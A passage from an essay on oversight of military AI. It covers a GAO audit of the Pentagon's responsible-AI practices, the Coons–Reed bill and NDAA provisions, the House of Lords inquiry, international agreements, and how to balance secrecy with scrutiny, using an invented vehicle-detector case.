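|---|---|
| Did any of its requirements match the department's tenets? | Four said none did |
| Will people monitor its outputs continuously after deployment? | Seven said yes, three did not know |
| Had the office identified operational risks? | Six had, four had not |
| Did guidance set up an oversight body? | Nine had done this or started to |
| Did guidance set up oversight activities? | Seven had taken steps |

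The first answer matters because requirements define what a developer must deliver. If none of them reflects the tenets, a company can supply exactly what the department ordered and ignore the tenets completely. The four offices that had identified no operational risks may be more worrying than the six that had, because they may not have looked for any. Some of the projects were at an early stage, which could also explain why no risks had been identified.

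Ten cases are too few to show how common any of this is. The department's own officials say its count of 378 uses of AI is probably too low. Even if the auditors had picked ten of the 378 at random, a result of four in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12% and 74%. They did not pick at random, so the uncertainty is greater still, and GAO cautions against generalising. The answers are also officials' own accounts. Seven said that their systems will have continuous monitoring, but this is only a plan, and a shortage of staff could prevent it.

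But ten cases can disprove a claim that the department follows its tenets everywhere, and they can also show where to look next. Three officials close enough to a project to answer for it did not know whether anyone would monitor it, which is a good reason to ask about monitoring in the other 368.

The findings on staff and meetings do not depend on the sample. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. One of the ten was for an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post on the audit. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025, and it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. Officials in four parts of the department said that during the gap they had run into problems other council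 members could have helped with. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished.

An Air Force respondent complained that companies gave too little information about their proprietary models' data, algorithms or characteristics. Better contracts could remove much of this opacity. But in April 2026 GAO reported that the department was one of four agencies whose policies did not require officials to collect lessons from buying AI, such as which contract terms on data rights and testing had worked. An office may therefore buy a model it cannot inspect even though another office has negotiated access to a supplier's test data.

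The department agreed by email with both October recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the staff shortage. It had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR. Eight days is too short a time to judge it by, but its record on older recommendations is less encouraging. GAO had asked for a timetable for defining the department's AI workforce, and the department partly agreed but had sent GAO no update by September 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said in a January 2026 speech that moving too slowly on military AI was a bigger danger than imperfect alignment, so the department's leadership may not treat these gaps as urgent.

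Auditors need to distinguish promised fixes from completed ones. The Pentagon's inspector general, an internal watchdog, does this in an evaluation of how the department's chief AI office governs and buys AI, published with secret passages blacked out. A recommendation is "resolved" when managers agree to act or propose something that would fix the problem, and "closed" only when the inspectors have verified the fix. An agreement by email can therefore resolve a recommendation but cannot close it.

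### What Congress could require

Congress can legislate as well as request audits. On 8 June 2026 two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put the Pentagon's reviews of autonomous weapons into law and extend them to "artificial intelligence capabilities". The Office of Senator Chris Coons (2026) said the bill was meant to prevent deadly accidents and would also direct the Pentagon to use the technology.

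The bill would make one official, the under secretary for research and engineering, responsible for verifying each system before development and again before fielding. The under secretary would consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the second stage. This improves on the current rule for autonomous weapons, under which three officials approve and none is clearly accountable for the result. Each verification would be valid for three years. The testing office would have to ensure that systems, including those not on its oversight list, work against an adaptive enemy, but the bill does not specify how the office would do this with its 30 remaining civilians.

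Some of the bill's wording would cause problems when a model is opaque. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified system would also count as verified. A company could easily describe a retrained detector that way, and nobody could tell from the weights whether the description was accurate, though the bill also requires further tests after changes, which would catch some of the differences. The bill might also not cover the vehicle detector at all. The detector seems to be an AI capability, but the exceptions include autonomous or semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a government lawyer could argue that this includes software for finding targets.

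The under secretary could also waive an updated legal review for more than a year during a conflict, which is when commanders are most likely to use the system.

The bill's most unusual provision covers weapons that no human continuously monitors. The secretary of defense could exempt such a weapon from the bill's rules after reviewing it and finding it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would first have to notify the congressional defence committees, and any one of them could block the exemption by objecting within 30 days. Legislators would therefore have a say before anyone used the weapon, whereas under the existing reporting duty they learn of waivers afterwards. The committee veto may be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one house of Congress overrule an executive decision without passing new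 legislation, and a single committee has an even weaker claim to that power.

The bill would ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, and using lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgement. It would also ban most warrantless AI surveillance of people in the United States. The Pentagon would report to the defence committees every January until 2037, but only on "the administration of this section". The bill does not require the report to include the number of systems reviewed, refused and exempted, or the number of incidents, all of which a useful report would include. It also does not require the Pentagon to publish the report.

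The bill has not become law as a standalone measure, but the Senate Armed Services Committee put language that largely tracks the Coons–Reed text into its annual defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep lethal force under human authority, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). In *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*, Wilbanks and Chappell (2026) welcomed the Senate's efforts but thought that important gaps remained in the protection of civilians.

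Both chambers also considered ways to record AI failures. The Senate committee's summary, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, included a central repository for incident reports. A House Armed Services Committee draft included a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Central records could have linked the tractor in the invented case to the similar report from another unit 11 days earlier.

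On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a version negotiated from the two chambers' bills, but Congress still had to vote on it. Negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions, so the June language may not become law. The new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), does include a section on the operational testing office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. That could matter to outsiders, because the office had taken its public reports off its website.

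The latest defence authorisation act in force, for fiscal year 2026, has a whole subtitle on AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). According to the research group LawAI, one result is a standard framework for assessing the AI models the department already uses, with department-wide guidelines for buying new ones. A common framework would let auditors compare the vehicle detector's test results with those of another system without learning a new format for each.

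### The Lords inquiry

British oversight has relied more on occasional inquiries. A House of Lords committee spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapon systems and published *Proceed with Caution* that December. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, keep human control at every stage of a system's life, and prohibit AI in nuclear command and control. It also wanted Parliament to have enough information and time to scrutinise the subject.

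The government replied in February 2024. It shared many of the committee's aims but declined to adopt a definition. It promised to maintain human political control of nuclear weapons at all times, a narrower commitment than banning AI from the systems that support a decision.

Because the government has refused to define autonomous weapons, legislators cannot get a meaningful answer when they ask how many the country has. The government had reason to be cautious, since a national definition could constrain it in international talks or become outdated. But it could adopt a rough definition for counting and revise it later. Lords committees of this kind dissolve after they report, so the people who had learned most about the subject no longer had a standing role in following it up. The ministry published its approval directive, JSP 936, later that year, and other committees have to find out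 whether staff obey it.

### What states have agreed

Governments have made several agreements about military AI, none of which gives one state the right to inspect another's systems:

| Agreement | On explanation | On accountability | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-led Political Declaration, 2023 | A state's own defence staff should be able to audit methods, data and documents | Use within a responsible human chain of command | China, Russia and India, among others |
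| Seoul summit's Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Relevant staff should be able to understand, explain and trace outputs | Responsibility can never pass to a machine | China and Russia |
| A Coruña summit's declaration, 2026 | Emphasis on testing, risk assessment and training | Human responsibility and clear chains of command | The United States and China |
| General Assembly resolution 79/239, 2024 | No duty to explain outputs | International law applies throughout a system's life | Russia and North Korea voted against |
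| Geneva guiding principles on autonomous weapons, 2019 | None | Human responsibility, because accountability cannot pass to machines | Adopted by consensus |

None of these texts is legally binding. Existing treaties on attacks and weapons reviews already bind their members, so the new agreements mostly add shared expectations that other governments can cite against a state. The agreements also contain much stronger commitments on accountability than on explanation. Officials can insist that humans remain responsible without giving up any systems, whereas a promise to explain outputs could rule out some they already use.

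Nearly 60 states had endorsed the Political Declaration by late 2024. It would let an American auditor with the right clearance see how a contractor trained the vehicle detector, but would give no access to an allied parliament or the tractor driver's family. The Seoul text is more demanding, and few of today's neural networks would meet it if "explain" meant giving the true reason for a single output. States can sign it comfortably because nobody checks how they interpret "explain".

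The summits on responsible military AI have also lost support. The first, in The Hague in 2023, produced a call to action that the United States and China endorsed. About 60 countries endorsed the Seoul blueprint the next year, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. The signatories agreed to share information about their national oversight where security allows, which could let outsiders see slightly more, but the countries with the largest AI programmes made no such promise.

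The General Assembly, which reaches more states, adopted resolution 79/239 in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions, and asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. A year later, its successor, resolution 80/58, called for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. The large majority for the first resolution is evidence of broad agreement that existing law applies to military AI, but it does not settle how that law applies to a system nobody can explain.

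The talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. These talks produced the guiding principles of 2019. The negotiators later had to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the treaty's review conference in November 2026, and in their drafts they have called for human judgement and control suited to the context. They work by consensus, so one government can block a result. Any elements they agreed on would not be binding until states turned them into a protocol and ratified it. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force in early December 2026.

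A large majority of the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, voted in December 2025 to continue work on the subject, although the United States and Russia opposed this. Campaigners have long argued for moving the negotiations there. A treaty agreed without the main military powers might still influence them, as the ban on anti-personnel mines has to some extent, but it would not give anyone access to their records.

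Even if the Geneva talks succeeded, they would also leave much of the problem unaddressed. They concern autonomous weapons, so they would not cover the vehicle detector, which only draws boxes. The broader agreements cover decision-support systems, but their commitments are the vaguest.

Allies may have more practical influence than any of these forums. A government that hosts another country's drones, or supplies it with intelligence, can ask for test results and the names of the people responsible for the system as a condition of its help. It has a strong reason to ask, because its ministers may have to explain a mistaken strike that began on its territory.

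### Secrecy and scrutiny

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some facts secret. If the ministry disclosed that the detector misses trucks under netting, enemy units would cover their trucks with netting. But it could disclose that the detector wrongly marks 2% of civilian objects as military, or that two of the ministry's ten oversight posts are vacant, without giving an enemy much help. If the ministry treats every document about a system as equally sensitive, it withholds error rates and staffing gaps along with the weaknesses an enemy could exploit.

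Secrecy is also harder to justify for facts about people than for facts about performance. The name of an official who accepted a risk may need protection, but the official's rank and the date of the decision seldom do. A ministry could likewise publish, for example, that it waived four reviews this year and that the longest waiver lasted 14 months, without naming the weapons.

Inspectors with security clearance are the best way to check facts that have to stay secret. They can read the full test report, compare it with the unit's orders and interview the operators. In the invented case, an inspector who did this before September might have noticed that the orders left out the height limit. Britain already uses a version of this for surveillance. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, employs inspectors to examine secret warrants, and publishes yearly figures on warrants and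 errors.

The public has to trust what such inspectors report, and has some reasons to doubt it. Inspectors rely on the ministry for access, they may grow sympathetic to the people they inspect, and few people have both a clearance and enough knowledge of machine learning to question a test report. If inspectors can take a serious finding only to the minister whose department they criticise, the ministry is still judging itself. It would help to give them the right to brief a committee of legislators in private, and to require the ministry to publish how many recommendations it has refused.

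Publishing records after a delay lets more people check the work, including engineers who would notice a badly designed trial. This suits records that lose their military value over time, such as the height from which a drone filmed a field two years ago. Test results are harder to release, because a weakness in one version of a model often survives in the next. The ministry could publish the detector's results on ambulances after a year and withhold its results on camouflaged trucks until it has retired the whole family of models.

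Delaying the release of test reports gives a ministry time to alter them. To guard against this, the ministry could publish a digital fingerprint of each report on the day testers finish it. The fingerprint is a short string of characters calculated from the document. It does not reveal the contents, but changing a single word would produce a different fingerprint. When the ministry releases the report, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and check whether the document has changed. This method cannot detect a report that was false from the start, so inspectors would still have to watch some of the trials.

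Officials can also abuse delay for political reasons, since those whom disclosure would embarrass often choose its date. The Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab school strike reportedly remained almost finished for months before an election. A legislature can reduce the temptation by setting the length of the delay in law before any incident and letting someone outside the ministry, such as a judge, decide whether to extend it.
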